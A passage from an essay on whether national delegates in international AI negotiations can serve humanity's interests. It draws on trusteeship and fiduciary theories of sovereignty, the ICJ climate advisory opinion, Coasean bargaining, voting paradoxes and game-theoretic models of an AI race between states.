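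The resulting duty is limited. A government must take foreigners' interests into account when it makes and carries out policy, and must give the people it affects some say in the decision. It must accommodate them where the state loses nothing by doing so, and in a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. Otherwise it may still put its own citizens first, provided it is accountable to outsiders "to some non-negligible degree". The duty applies to legislatures and courts as well as ministries. It applies even if other states do not reciprocate, although a government may take this into account when deciding what to do.

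Benvenisti keeps the duty small because states have no adequate system for sharing heavier burdens. He also cares more about voice than money. Benvenisti (2015) writes in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* that global taxes that move wealth from rich to poor still treat poor people as objects rather than agents.

Benvenisti thinks parts of this are already law, citing the rule against abusing one's rights and the rights of passage through straits and across another state's land. The final report on his research project, CORDIS's *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, goes further and concludes that the law already obliges states to consider others, even though it does not acknowledge this view of sovereignty. These examples show that sovereignty has limits, but a ship's right to sail through a strait is much narrower than a general right of foreigners to be heard. Von Bogdandy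 and Schmalz also suggest that Benvenisti presents the world too uniformly, and that what sovereignty means for a particular state should depend partly on its constitution.

### Fiduciaries of humanity

In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent make a stronger claim than Benvenisti, who starts with sovereign states and adds duties to them. They argue that international law gives states public power only on condition that they use it on behalf of everyone subject to it. This makes states fiduciaries, a term for anyone who holds entrusted power over another person's interests, such as a guardian or a company director. On their account, a state that breaks the condition undermines its own claim to authority.

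One way to test a policy is to ask whether it could be understood as done on behalf of the people subject to it. Compulsory health warnings on cigarette packets limit what tobacco companies may say, but they pass because the government can justify them publicly to everyone, including the companies. Torture fails because nobody can torture a person on that person's behalf.

Refugees are their clearest case of a duty to outsiders. States have divided the earth's surface among themselves. If every state could turn away a person who had fled their own country, that person would be trespassing wherever they stood, and nobody could say that the division was on behalf of all humanity. So each state must help protect people whose own state no longer protects them.

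However, Gowder (2017) explains in *Institutions and Instrumentalization in International Law* that a state's duties to humanity as a whole are secondary and shared with other states and international institutions. A patient in Nairobi whose hospital loses power because of an American AI model is not subject to American authority in the way that a detainee or a refugee at the border is. The United States therefore seems to owe the patient only the secondary duty, and when many states share a duty, each can wait for the others to act. Benvenisti's weaker theory may do more for this patient, because it covers anyone a policy might affect.

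The international lawyer Frédéric Mégret admires the ambition of *Fiduciaries of Humanity* but thinks its two aims, describing the law as it is and improving it, are incompatible. He argues that the theory is most convincing when it explains duties that international lawyers already accept, and least plausible where no rule exists and a theory would be most useful. He also doubts that it describes how states behave. New states have mostly won recognition by controlling a territory and a population, and hardly anyone in a diplomatic negotiation talks as if a government's authority depended on how it treats people.

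Criddle and Fox-Decent answer the objection that states don't behave this way by pointing to torture. Many governments torture, yet even they accept that torture is forbidden, so widespread violation doesn't prove that a rule is not law. This reply is persuasive about torture, which governments deny or make excuses for, but less persuasive about the duty to humanity at large, because governments that put their own companies ahead of foreigners rarely see any need to hide it.

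### What the World Court said

In 2025 the phrase "trustees of humanity" appeared in an opinion of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Students from the Pacific islands had campaigned for the Court to say what states must do about climate change. Vanuatu took up their campaign, and in March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion.

Many participants in the case invoked intergenerational equity, or fairness between generations. The International Court of Justice (2025) said this expresses the idea that "present generations are trustees of humanity" who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on to future generations. The trustees here are all people now alive, not states. Benvenisti's theory, by contrast, is mainly about what governments owe to people outside their borders.

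Its legal force is modest. Advisory opinions do not bind states, though governments and courts take them seriously as statements of existing law. The Court also placed intergenerational equity *infra legem*, "within the law", so judges may use it to choose between readings of a rule but not to override or go beyond the rule. States need to give due regard to future generations when they decide how to fulfil their obligations, but the Court added that intergenerational equity is not a standalone obligation within the climate treaties. A state therefore can't be in breach of the trusteeship alone; it has to break some other rule, which judges will have interpreted with future generations in mind.

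Fairness to future generations could still settle the meaning of an ambiguous word in a treaty, as the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment did for the Paris Agreement. The agreement says each new national climate plan "will" go beyond the previous one, which could be either a prediction or a command. The International Court of Justice relied on that duty to read it as a command, as Jannika Jahn and Nele Suchantke explain in Völkerrechtsblog's *From Carbon Sovereignty to Trusteeship of the Climate Commons* (2025). So far, though, there are few binding international rules on AI to interpret in this way.

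Jahn and Suchantke favour a bolder reading, in which the Court transfers the trusteeship from present generations to states. They can point out that the Court directs the duty of due regard at states, and that it held that duties to protect the climate are owed to all states, so any state may complain of a breach even if it is uninjured. This is a reasonable argument about where the law is heading, but in the passage on trustees, the Court gives that title only to present generations. Rauber, a more cautious commentator, calls the paragraph "rather jaw-dropping" in Völkerrechtsblog's *Custom Entrenchment Interpretation* but accepts that it creates no self-standing duty.

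Others think the Court was too timid. International Law Blog's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations* (2026) compares the ICJ unfavourably with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose judges described humanity as a "moral and legal community that endures over time" and said that the right to a healthy climate protects all of humanity.

Benvenisti replied to the opinion in a 2026 essay. According to its abstract in International Law Reporter's *Benvenisti* (2026), he thinks the Court supported his theory by rejecting a purely domestic view of sovereigns' responsibilities, treating sovereignty as part of a wider order, and requiring states to have regard for others. He also says the Court developed the theory in ways he had not foreseen, but left open when states' obligations over greenhouse gas emissions arise, a question he thinks trusteeship can answer.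 The support is limited, however, because nothing in the passage on trustees requires a government to hear foreigners or explain itself to them, and those duties are at the heart of his 2013 proposal.

Another part of the opinion probably matters more to negotiators. The International Court of Justice confirmed that states have a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment, because uncoordinated efforts may achieve little. Customary duties generally bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The same reasoning would easily apply to dangerous AI, but this duty covers only the environment, so no court could apply it if an AI system shut down another country's banks.

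### Enforcement and appointment

Humanity can't sue a state the way an orphan can sue a trustee who squanders their inheritance. The International Court of Justice decides disputes only between states, and only when they have accepted its jurisdiction. *Law as Provocation* (Policy Center for the New South, 2026) makes the realist case that even the climate opinion cannot compel states to comply. In *AJIL Symposium*, the human rights lawyer Christopher McCrudden raises the same difficulty about the duties Benvenisti describes, noting that the foreigners affected could not enforce them internationally or in their own courts.

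McCrudden accepts, though, that the duties would provide strong political arguments and might count in the courts of the state that took the decision. Benvenisti places much hope in such courts. His duties are mostly about procedure, and national judges already check whether officials considered the interests they were required to consider. Relying on national courts works reasonably well for a domestic regulation with effects abroad. It works badly for negotiations, which judges in most countries leave largely to the government, and hardly at all in a country without independent courts.

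McCrudden's other main objection is that humanity never appointed states as its trustees. Benvenisti suggests that states hold their territory under something like a collective decision at the global level, but McCrudden finds no evidence that such a decision was ever made. Benvenisti cites Hugo Grotius, who borrowed Cicero's comparison of territory to theatre seats that people may occupy during the show, and Emer de Vattel, who wrote in 1758 that the earth belongs to mankind in general. Both were making philosophical arguments about law, which don't show that the decision took place.

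Benvenisti can instead rely on people's equal moral worth, which doesn't depend on a founding event. McCrudden objects that Benvenisti never explains why people have equal worth, which makes it hard to tell what follows from it. Equal worth might require states only to respect foreigners' human rights, not to weigh every effect of every policy. McCrudden agrees that states have moral duties beyond their borders, but he would rather base them on self-interest, existing treaty promises, or membership of a shared community.

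Mégret makes a similar objection to Criddle and Fox-Decent. He finds it mysterious how a state becomes a fiduciary, and suggests that people might well ask who requested its services, since many would rather have a bad government of their own than a good one run by somebody else.

Someone can have a duty to people who never appointed them. A driver, for example, must take care not to hit pedestrians but does not represent them. If states' duty to humanity is of this kind, the objection does not defeat it, but the duty can't supply the authorisation that delegates lack. A government may be obliged to consider people abroad carefully without having any right to speak for them.

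### The colonial record

Trusteeship also has a bad history. Vattel used it to justify colonies, arguing that crowded Europeans could lawfully settle land that its inhabitants, whom he called savages, did not particularly need. The powers that divided up Africa at the Berlin conference of 1884–85 announced their concern for the moral and material well-being of its peoples. Later the League of Nations used the language of trusteeship for the territories it handed to the victors of the First World War.

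These uses reflected a flaw in the principle itself, as well as hypocrisy. The introduction to a 2015 special issue of Theoretical Inquiries in Law explains that if sovereigns must use the earth for everyone's benefit, a sovereign who fails to do so seems to forfeit it to somebody who will. In the same issue, the historian Andrew Fitzmaurice traces how a duty to protect others turned into a licence to conquer them and save them from their own "barbarity".

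Criddle and Fox-Decent answer that colonialism was at fault, not the fiduciary idea. Mégret finds the two hard to separate, because colonial rulers always said they were acting for the good of the people they ruled. Fox-Decent and Ian Dahlman take the worry more seriously in their article on indigenous peoples, where they make consultation a major part of any acceptable trusteeship.

Benvenisti's reply is better, mainly because the duty he proposes gives states no new powers. Colonial trustees went abroad and made decisions for other people, whereas Benvenisti wants foreigners to be able to raise objections when a government makes its own decisions. He keeps the word "trustee" deliberately. "Stewardship" sounds nicer, he says, but lacks the history that puts people on their guard. Because we should not simply trust trustees, they have to prove that they are serving our interests.

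One remaining difficulty is that the duties apply to every state equally. McCrudden points out that Haiti would owe them to Americans just as the United States would owe them to Haitians. A right to be heard most benefits those who can afford to use it. According to Opinio Juris' *Eyal Benvenisti’s World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)* (2013), lobbyists and campaign groups already present foreign interests in Washington, and the campaign groups tend to choose causes they think they can win. If a small country held hearings on its AI policy, the best-prepared foreign participants might well be lawyers for an American AI company.

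### On whose behalf does the Security Council act?

Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, UN members give the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, and agree that the Council "acts on their behalf" in carrying it out. States accepted this appointment when they joined, so it doesn't depend on an imagined founding decision. The Council must follow the purposes and principles of the UN, and it reports to the General Assembly every year.

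But the members the Security Council acts for are states. When it debates AI, its fifteen governments act on behalf of all 193. That is a wider responsibility than an ordinary delegation has, but it gives no standing to people whose governments neglect them. The Council's accountability is also weak. The General Assembly elects ten of the fifteen for two-year terms and can decline to elect them again later, but it has no such power over the five permanent members. Devika Hovell treats the Council as a fiduciary in an article for William & Mary Law Review's *The Future of Fiduciary Law Symposium* (2021). The wording of Article 24 suggests that the beneficiaries would be the member states, and humanity would benefit only through them.

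### What the limited duty would require in AI talks

Suppose a government applied Benvenisti's limited duty to the hypothetical clause on testing frontier models for attacks on power grids and banks. The clause would cost the country's companies $50 million a year and prevent $30 million of damage at home and $570 million abroad.

The work would start in the capital, because the duty belongs to the state. Before settling its position, the foreign ministry would find out who abroad the clause would protect and ask them about it. It would do better to approach some grid operators and banks in poorly defended countries, and people whose own government has no seat at the talks, than to publish a draft position and invite comments, which would mostly attract people who already have lobbyists. Officials would also have to consider the interests of future generations, whom nobody can consult.

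At the conference, the delegation would have to give reasons, which the consensus rule does not require. It would have to explain why its companies' $50 million should count for more than $570 million of damage to others. It could keep some details secret, such as weaknesses in its country's networks. The government would also have to let the delegate report the answers and ask for new instructions, because otherwise the delegate couldn't act on what the foreigners said.

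Then there is the cost. Allowing for the damage prevented at home, the clause would leave the country $20 million a year worse off, so the ordinary duty to accommodate foreigners at no cost would not require the government to accept it. Other countries could change that by offering $20 million, which they could easily afford out of the $570 million they would save. A delegation acting in good faith would therefore say what it would take to get its agreement. (Asking the victims to pay looks rather shabby if the dangerous models come from the delegation's own country.)

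If nobody pays, the answer depends on whether the harm counts as a catastrophe. The annual average of $570 million might represent regular frauds and short power cuts, which Benvenisti's minimum would let a government leave others to bear. It could also represent a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a collapse costing $570 billion, in which case the government should probably accept the $20 million loss even if its rivals refuse to do the same. Benvenisti sets no threshold for a catastrophe, and the government that would have to pay also decides whether the danger is serious enough.

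## Do national positions add up to a common good?

In the power-grid example, other countries could have paid the blocking government $20 million a year to agree. Its delegate could have accepted without any concern for foreigners. This view of partial delegates is more optimistic than those drawn from ethics and law so far. If each delegate represents one country's interests and all are free to make deals, perhaps their bargaining will benefit everyone.

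The best argument for this view goes back to economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony*, a book about cooperation between states, illustrates it with a paint factory whose soot lands on the washing at a nearby laundry. Stopping the soot would cost the factory $10,000, while moving the washing indoors would cost the laundry $20,000. If the law makes the factory pay for the damage, the factory will spend the $10,000 to stop the soot. If the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry will offer it between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop, and both will be better off. The soot stops either way, and the law only determines who pays. Keohane adds that sovereignty works much like a right to pollute, because the burden falls on whoever suffers the harm.

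Coase concluded that when bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the arrangement with the greatest total value, whoever starts with the legal right. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives the modern conditions: rights are clear and enforced, everyone has complete information, and negotiating is free. The result will be good for humanity only if everyone affected also has an advocate in the talks and the winners can compensate the losers.

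Coase didn't think the world was like this. According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020), he used the costless bargain as a "convenient fiction" for attacking other economists' reasoning, and about two-thirds of his article is about how costly coordination is. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the others are keeping it. Keohane thinks it "absolutely clear" that world politics meets none of Coase's conditions. But failing to meet some conditions does more damage than failing to meet others, and a small example helps to show which.

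### Ten states and a rule worth 20

Suppose ten states are negotiating a rule on AI. Two of them are home to the companies that make frontier models, and the rule would cost each of those two $30 billion a year. The other eight would each gain $10 billion a year because fewer accidents would reach them. The gains total $80 billion and the losses $60 billion, so the world would be $20 billion a year better off.

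A total in dollars is only a rough measure of the global common good, because a dollar matters more to a poor country than to a rich one and a total doesn't show who gets what. Still, this rule could leave all ten states better off, which makes it a very good candidate.

If each state has a veto, the builders will block the proposal. Coase would advise the other eight states to pay them to accept it. If the eight contribute 7.5 each, they raise 60, which covers the builders' losses, and each contributor keeps 2.5. If they contribute 8 each, the builders receive 32 apiece and all ten states finish 2 ahead, so ten selfish delegates would have produced a good result for everyone they represent.

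But a state gets the benefit of the rule whether or not it contributes. If one of the eight refuses, the other seven can still cover the cost by paying about 8.6 each, and the one that refused keeps its full benefit of 10. This is free-riding, and each of the eight would rather the others paid. If two refuse, the remaining six have to pay 10 each and gain nothing overall, so the deal collapses.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier economists had overlooked the choice of whether to take part. In their model, each party makes that choice first, and only those who take part then bargain. The outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient. In the ten-state example, an outcome in which seven states pay is stable because each knows that the deal will fail if it leaves. An outcome in which nobody pays is also stable,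 because no state can afford 60 alone.

Dixit and Olson found that even very small transaction costs prevent the efficient outcome, and that a kind of coercion would restore it. No one can tax the eight states the way a government taxes its citizens to pay for clean air. The states may still do better than the model predicts. When Hong and Lim (2016) ran the game as an experiment, players fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted, particularly in larger groups.

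Being able to exclude those who don't pay doesn't fully solve the problem either. Ellingsen and Paltseva imagine two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they share the cost of the good cable equally, each gains 8. If family A refuses to contribute, family B does best to buy the poor cable alone and sell A access for 10, which leaves B with a gain of 5 and A with a gain of 10. A therefore gains more by refusing, but the island gets the worse cable. A government could similarly let others fund an international institute for testing AI models and negotiate access later.

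### Why delegates misstate what they would accept

So far we have assumed everyone knows that the rule costs each builder 30 and gives each of the others 10. In real talks, a government usually knows its own figures better than others do, and it has good reason to lie about them. A builder that claims to lose 40 may get a bigger payment. The other states will say the rule is worth little to them.

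Better procedures can reduce this problem but not remove it. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object, when either might value it more. They proved that no procedure can complete every worthwhile deal if both sides are free to walk away and no outsider subsidises them. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, a later paper on the theorem, explains that each side must receive enough from the deal to make honesty worthwhile, and the gains from trade are too small to give both sides that much.

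We can apply this to the ten states by treating the two builders as a single seller of consent and the other eight as a single buyer, though this ignores the free-riding. The rule costs the builders 60 in total and is worth 80 to the others. Suppose each side knows only its own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each side writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, the deal goes ahead at the midpoint of the two prices.

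Two other economists, Chatterjee and Samuelson, had worked out how rational players would play this game. The builders would write down 65 and the other side about 62, so there would be no deal, although with honest bids they would have settled at 70. The players reach agreement only when the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 25, and here the difference is 20. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that under these assumptions no other voluntary procedure produces a larger gain on average.

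In the game, 7 of the 16 worthwhile deals fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get about 84 percent of the possible gain. An outside subsidy could rescue the failed deals, but it would have to be about 17 per negotiation, which is as much as the average possible gain, and there is no one outside humanity to pay it.

The theorem also requires doubt about whether the deal is worthwhile. If everyone knew that the rule cost the builders less than 70 and was worth more than 70 to the others, they could agree on 70. Private information should therefore hinder agreement only a little when a rule plainly prevents a catastrophe, and much more when its value is modest or disputed. The value of many proposed AI rules is currently disputed because governments disagree about how large the dangers are.

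Laboratory evidence supports the theorem. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *An experimental study of the effect of private information*, had people bargain in pairs and found significantly more waste when the players did not know each other's values. The economist Eric Maskin argues that the cause is monopoly power, and that spillovers such as soot have no special role. He is probably right, but this doesn't help the eight states much, because only two countries can sell them what they want. If both have a veto, the eight need to buy from both.

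### Wealth and bargaining power

A country can need protection badly and still have little to offer for it. Coase's result is that the final arrangement is the same whoever starts with the rights. In Medema's careful statement, this holds only if, among other things, lack of wealth doesn't limit how people register what they value. Suppose four of the eight states are poor and can raise no more than 3 each. Even if the four richer states give up everything they would gain, the total is 52, which is 8 less than the builders need. The rule then fails, although it would do as much good as before.

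Power also affects how states divide the gain. The builders can do without the rule more easily than the others, so they might hold out for nearly 80. Each builder would then come out about 10 ahead, and the other eight states would gain almost nothing. The world's total gain would still be 20, so someone who cares only about the total won't mind. But it seems odd to call the result a common good when two states profit from agreeing not to endanger the rest.

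Coase described a related tactic: a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops might enlarge the herd so that the neighbour will pay more to have it reduced. He treated this as a manoeuvre before the agreement that would not affect the final outcome. The tactic is more worrying with AI, because a state that builds a riskier system to have something to trade away has already exposed everyone to the risk.

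### Voting instead of paying

The ten states could avoid compensation by voting. Eight would gain and two would lose, so a majority would pass the rule and the world would be 20 better off.

But suppose the builders would each lose 50 under the rule. The losses now come to 100 and the gains are still 80, so the world would be 20 worse off. The vote is again eight to two in favour, because each state has one vote however much it gains or loses. In both cases, the rule would pass by majority vote, but the builders would block it if they had a veto.

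The builders could try to buy votes. If they pay three of the eight 12 each to switch sides, the vote is tied and the rule fails. But the other five have lost the rule and received nothing, so one of them will offer to vote against it for much less than 12. If the builders accept and stop paying one of their three original allies, that state can join the four still in favour. Those five can then offer somebody else a little money to bring the rule back, and the builders will respond with a better offer.

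Keohane relies on this kind of instability when he warns that bargains among more than two parties may have no stable solution. Ellingsen and Paltseva reply that an unpredictable outcome need not be a bad one. They are right about the logic, but a conference still trading votes on its last night may well end without an agreement.

### A majority of states and a majority of people

A vote among states also counts each government equally, whatever the size of its population. *The General Assembly*, a chapter on UN reform, notes that China, with about 1.4 billion people, has the same vote there as Nauru, with about 13,000. The UNPA Campaign's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?*, from about 2013, calculates that the 128 least populous members held two-thirds of the votes but only 8.4 percent of the world's people. According to WFM-Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions Without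 Charter Amendment* (2017), the 65 smallest states, with 1 percent of the world's population, could block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority. Both groups campaign for UN reform, but these figures are simple calculations from population sizes.

Making all the states the same size would not solve the problem. Suppose there are three states with three voters each. Voters in two of them favour a rule by 2 to 1, and all three voters in the third oppose it. If every delegate follows the majority at home, the states vote 2 to 1 for the rule, even though the voters oppose it by 5 to 4. The two opponents in the first two states are not counted because each delegate casts a single national vote.

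Feix, Lepelley and colleagues calculated how often this should happen when states have equal populations and voters have two options (*The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, 2002). With three large states, the probability is 16.2 percent if every voter in effect tosses a coin, and 12.5 percent if every possible split within a state is equally likely. If the electorate as a whole is evenly divided, the probability rises quickly to about 20 percent as the number of states grows. When one side has a clear overall lead, having more states makes a reversal less likely.

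Their real cases include the British election of 1951, in which Labour won more votes than the Conservatives but 26 fewer seats. A closer parallel to diplomacy is the joint council of 18 towns in and around Caen in France. In the 2001 local elections, left-wing parties won 54 percent of the votes and 13 of the towns, but the right won the city of Caen and all 26 of its seats on the council. The left got 26 of the council's 70 seats.

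Majority opinion isn't a reliable guide to the common good, since four people who want a rule may have far more at stake than five who don't. National positions in international talks are even less reliable, because hardly any government asks its citizens about an AI rule before instructing its delegate.

### People without a delegate

When the ten-state rule leaves each builder 50 worse off, the ten states together lose 20. If the rule also brought gains of 40 to people who have no delegate, the world would be 20 better off with it. The vote would still be eight to two, and the builders would still veto the rule if they could, because those gains give none of the ten delegates a reason to change position.

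The omission can also have the opposite effect. If a deal makes every state in the talks a little richer by moving dangerous testing to a place that none of them governs, all ten delegates can sign it in good conscience, because they have done exactly what their governments asked.

Future people can't send a delegate or offer the builders anything. In principle, a government could act for them by borrowing money to pay the builders now and leaving later generations to repay the loan, which would be fair if those generations received most of the benefit. But its present voters or rulers would decide whether to do this, and the government may care much more about its own country's grandchildren than other people's.

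Stateless people have no government whose job is to speak for them. The country where they live might do so, but if it doesn't want them there, it is unlikely to use its bargaining power for them.

A much larger group has a government that may not speak for them. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, 50 percent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2005. Democracy Without Borders reports that the institute's latest figure is 74 percent, or about 6 billion people, and that only 7 percent live in liberal democracies. Some of the 6 billion still have a voice, since the count includes India, where national elections are still contested. Even a dictator usually shares the public's interest in a working power grid.

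The difficulty is greatest when a government and its people want opposite things. Suppose a rule would limit the use of AI to monitor political opponents. A government that relies on such monitoring might count the rule as a loss of 10, although its people would be better off. Its delegate would then enter the people's gain as a loss, which distorts the total more than leaving their interests out.

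Elected governments do this too, though less often. The UNPA Campaign says that delegates represent, at best, the citizens who voted their government into power, and that minority parties outside the government have no influence in the General Assembly. This criticism seems too strong for issues like protecting hospitals from hackers, where a government's supporters and opponents need much the same thing. It is fairer when a rule divides a country, for example by protecting workers at the expense of technology companies.

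### Can talking change the numbers?

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), distinguished the will of all, which is a sum of private wills, from the general will, which aims at the common interest. Bargaining and voting among states take national positions as given and combine them, so they can produce only something like the will of all. Deliberation, in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds, could in principle come closer to the general will.

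Beliefs about the facts are the easiest thing to change. Suppose the ten-state rule seems to cost each builder 30, but the builders learn during the talks that it would also spare each of them 25 in damage from their own models. Their net cost is then 5 each, which the other eight states could cover by paying 1.25 apiece. If the rule would instead spare each builder 35, the builders gain from it and have no reason to veto it. This could easily happen with AI, because governments are still unsure what the technology will do to them. But delegates who admit that a rule is good for their own country give up the chance of being paid to accept it, so the builders may learn a lot in the talks and still deny it.

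Changing how much a government cares about foreigners is harder. Without compensation, a builder that loses 30 should support the rule only if it values foreigners' gains and losses at 60 percent or more of its own, because the net gain abroad is 50 (the others gain 80 and the second builder loses 30). If people without a delegate gain a further 40, the threshold falls to a third. For the power-grid clause, valuing foreigners a twentieth as much as compatriots was enough. Appeals to conscience have a reasonable chance when the damage abroad is many times the loss at home, but they are unlikely to persuade the builders here.

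Deliberation has one clear advantage over bargaining for people outside the talks. They have nothing to trade, so a bargain gives them nothing. In deliberation, any delegate can raise an argument about stateless people or the next century, and the others may feel they have to answer it. They may not answer it well, though, and delegations with large staffs will usually have more arguments ready than small ones.

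A delegate who is persuaded still has instructions to follow, and has to win over officials in the capital who did not hear the argument. Delegates from small missions often have more freedom, but their countries rarely build frontier AI.

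## Can self-interested states cooperate anyway?

The ten states' bargain works only if everyone keeps it, and there is no world government to punish a state that breaks it. Among scholars of international relations, realists think this lack of enforcement makes serious cooperation between rivals rare and fragile, while liberal institutionalists think selfish states can often keep agreements if they will deal with each other again and can see what the others are doing. If the institutionalists are right, humanity may have less need for delegates who represent it, because delegates pursuing their national interests would agree to much of what humanity needs.

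### Two answers to anarchy

Kenneth Waltz gave realism its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States live in anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them, so each has to look after its own security. Waltz defined the powerful as those who influence others more than others influence them (quoted in Reis, 2025, *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*). By this definition, even a deal that makes two countries richer can't make each more powerful than the other.

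John Mearsheimer goes further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argues that the safest course for a great power is to become as strong as possible, because other great powers can always hurt it and it can never be sure of their intentions, which may change with the next government. Even two governments that want only safety may race each other, since each has to prepare for the chance that the other wants more.

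In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepts that states are selfish and have no authority above them, but he thinks many deals fail because governments know too little about what other governments are doing and whether they will keep their promises. Institutions can supply some of that information.

Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) explains how cooperation might begin even without an institution. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play a simple game against each other many times. Tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move, won both of his tournaments. Axelrod found similar behaviour in the trenches of the First World War, where units that faced each other for weeks often tacitly agreed not to shoot to kill. Headquarters broke up these truces by ordering raids.

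### A race played once, and then repeatedly

Suppose two AI powers, A and B, each choose every year between restraining their most dangerous AI work and racing ahead. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each country.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get if both restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if the two countries play it only once, realists are right that both will race.

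Repetition can change that. Suppose each side shows restraint until the other races, then races forever. A country that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 this year, a gain of 1, but gets 1 instead of 3 in every later year, a loss of 2 each time. Let *w* be the weight a government puts on each year relative to the year before. The later years then have a total weight of *w*/(1 − *w*), so cheating brings no net gain if 2*w*/(1 − *w*) is at least 1. This means *w* must be at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third.

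A weight of a third is harder to reach than it sounds, because the weight includes the chance that there will be a next round. A government that values next year at 90 percent of this year, but sees only a 50 percent chance that the rivalry will continue in its present form, has a weight of 0.45. If both sides know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to show restraint in any round. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both race in it. That removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first.

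Repeated play makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual racing remains stable even when states are patient enough to sustain restraint. Patience also has a drawback, because states that expect to live with an agreement for decades have more reason to hold out for better terms.

### Caring about who gains more

In 1988 Joseph Grieco objected that this reasoning leaves out realists' main worry, which is that a rival will gain more from a deal. A state may then refuse even a deal that benefits it, because the rival could turn its extra gain into weapons or bargaining power. In Grieco's formula, a state values an outcome at its own gain minus *k* times the difference between the rival's gain and its own, where *k* measures how much the state cares about that difference.

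If both countries show restraint or both race, there is no gap between them, so their payoffs are still 3 and 1 respectively. If only one races, it gets 4 ahead, so its payoff rises to 4 + 4*k* and the other country's falls to −4*k*. The weight needed for restraint becomes (1 + 4*k*)/(3 + 4*k*), which is about 0.71 when *k* is 1, about 0.82 when *k* is 2, and approaches 1 as *k* grows.

This result depends on the formula's assumption that states enjoy being ahead as much as they dislike being behind. Grieco himself described states as mainly defensive. If a state dislikes being behind but doesn't enjoy being ahead, the lone racer's payoff returns to 4 and the threshold to one third, although each side then has more to lose from trusting a state that cheats.

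Concern about relative gains can also prevent a deal that neither side would break. Suppose a treaty would give A 4 and B 2, while racing gives each of them 1. If *k* is 1, B subtracts A's lead of 2 from its own 2, values the treaty at 0 and prefers the race. A could fix this by giving B 1, leaving both with 3. With AI, though, the two sides may disagree about who gains more. The leading country may object that a pause lets its rival catch up, while the rival may object that a pause keeps it in second place.

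Duncan Snidal replied that relative gains matter less in a world of many states, because two states that cooperate may both pull ahead of the rest. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a debate among Grieco, Powell and Snidal, Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. A research project described on CORDIS objects instead that Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods, on which other states can free-ride. This is a serious problem for AI, because if the United States and China restrained themselves, everyone else would be safer and other countries' developers would also get time to catch up.

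### When racing alone is dangerous for the racer

Now suppose that a country racing alone may lose control of its own system, and that this risk cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. Each country then does best to hold back if the other does, since 3 is more than 2, but it still does best to race if the other races, since 1 is more than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

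Neither side now wants to cheat, but each needs to trust the other. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*. A should therefore restrain if it is more than 50 percent confident that B will. Diplomats can handle this much more easily than a prisoner's dilemma, because a delegate who convinces the other side that their country intends to restrain has solved most of the problem.

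However, both governments have to recognise the danger. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) gives an example in which racing while the other holds back is worth 2 to one country but still 4 to the other. The second country races whatever the first does, so the first races too, though it would gladly have held back if the second had. An American president convinced by scientists of the risk can't rely on restraint from a Chinese leader who thinks those scientists are wrong, or the other way round.

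Relative gains can also bring the dilemma back. If racing alone leaves A with 2 and B with 0, A leads by 2. When *k* is 1, A values that outcome at 4, which again beats mutual restraint. Restraint stops being stable once *k* exceeds one half.

### When one round could settle everything

The threat of future racing deters a state from cheating only if the other side will still be able to race. Suppose racing alone for one round gives the racer a chance *q* of a permanent lead, after which it gets 4 every year and the other side cannot change this. In the original dilemma, the weight a state must place on the future to hold back then becomes 1/(3 − 3*q*). If *q* is one half, this threshold doubles from one third to two thirds. If *q* is two thirds or more, no amount of patience is enough.

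*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this worry by treating the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work, as a one-time event that ends the game. In the model, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the ordinary profits from cautious development then matter more. If the model is right, governments would do better to agree on limits early, before either thinks it is about to win.

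The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would give anyone a decisive military lead over a nuclear power. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he points out that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. Even an excellent missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that small nuclear devices could be smuggled across a border, as huge amounts of drugs already are.

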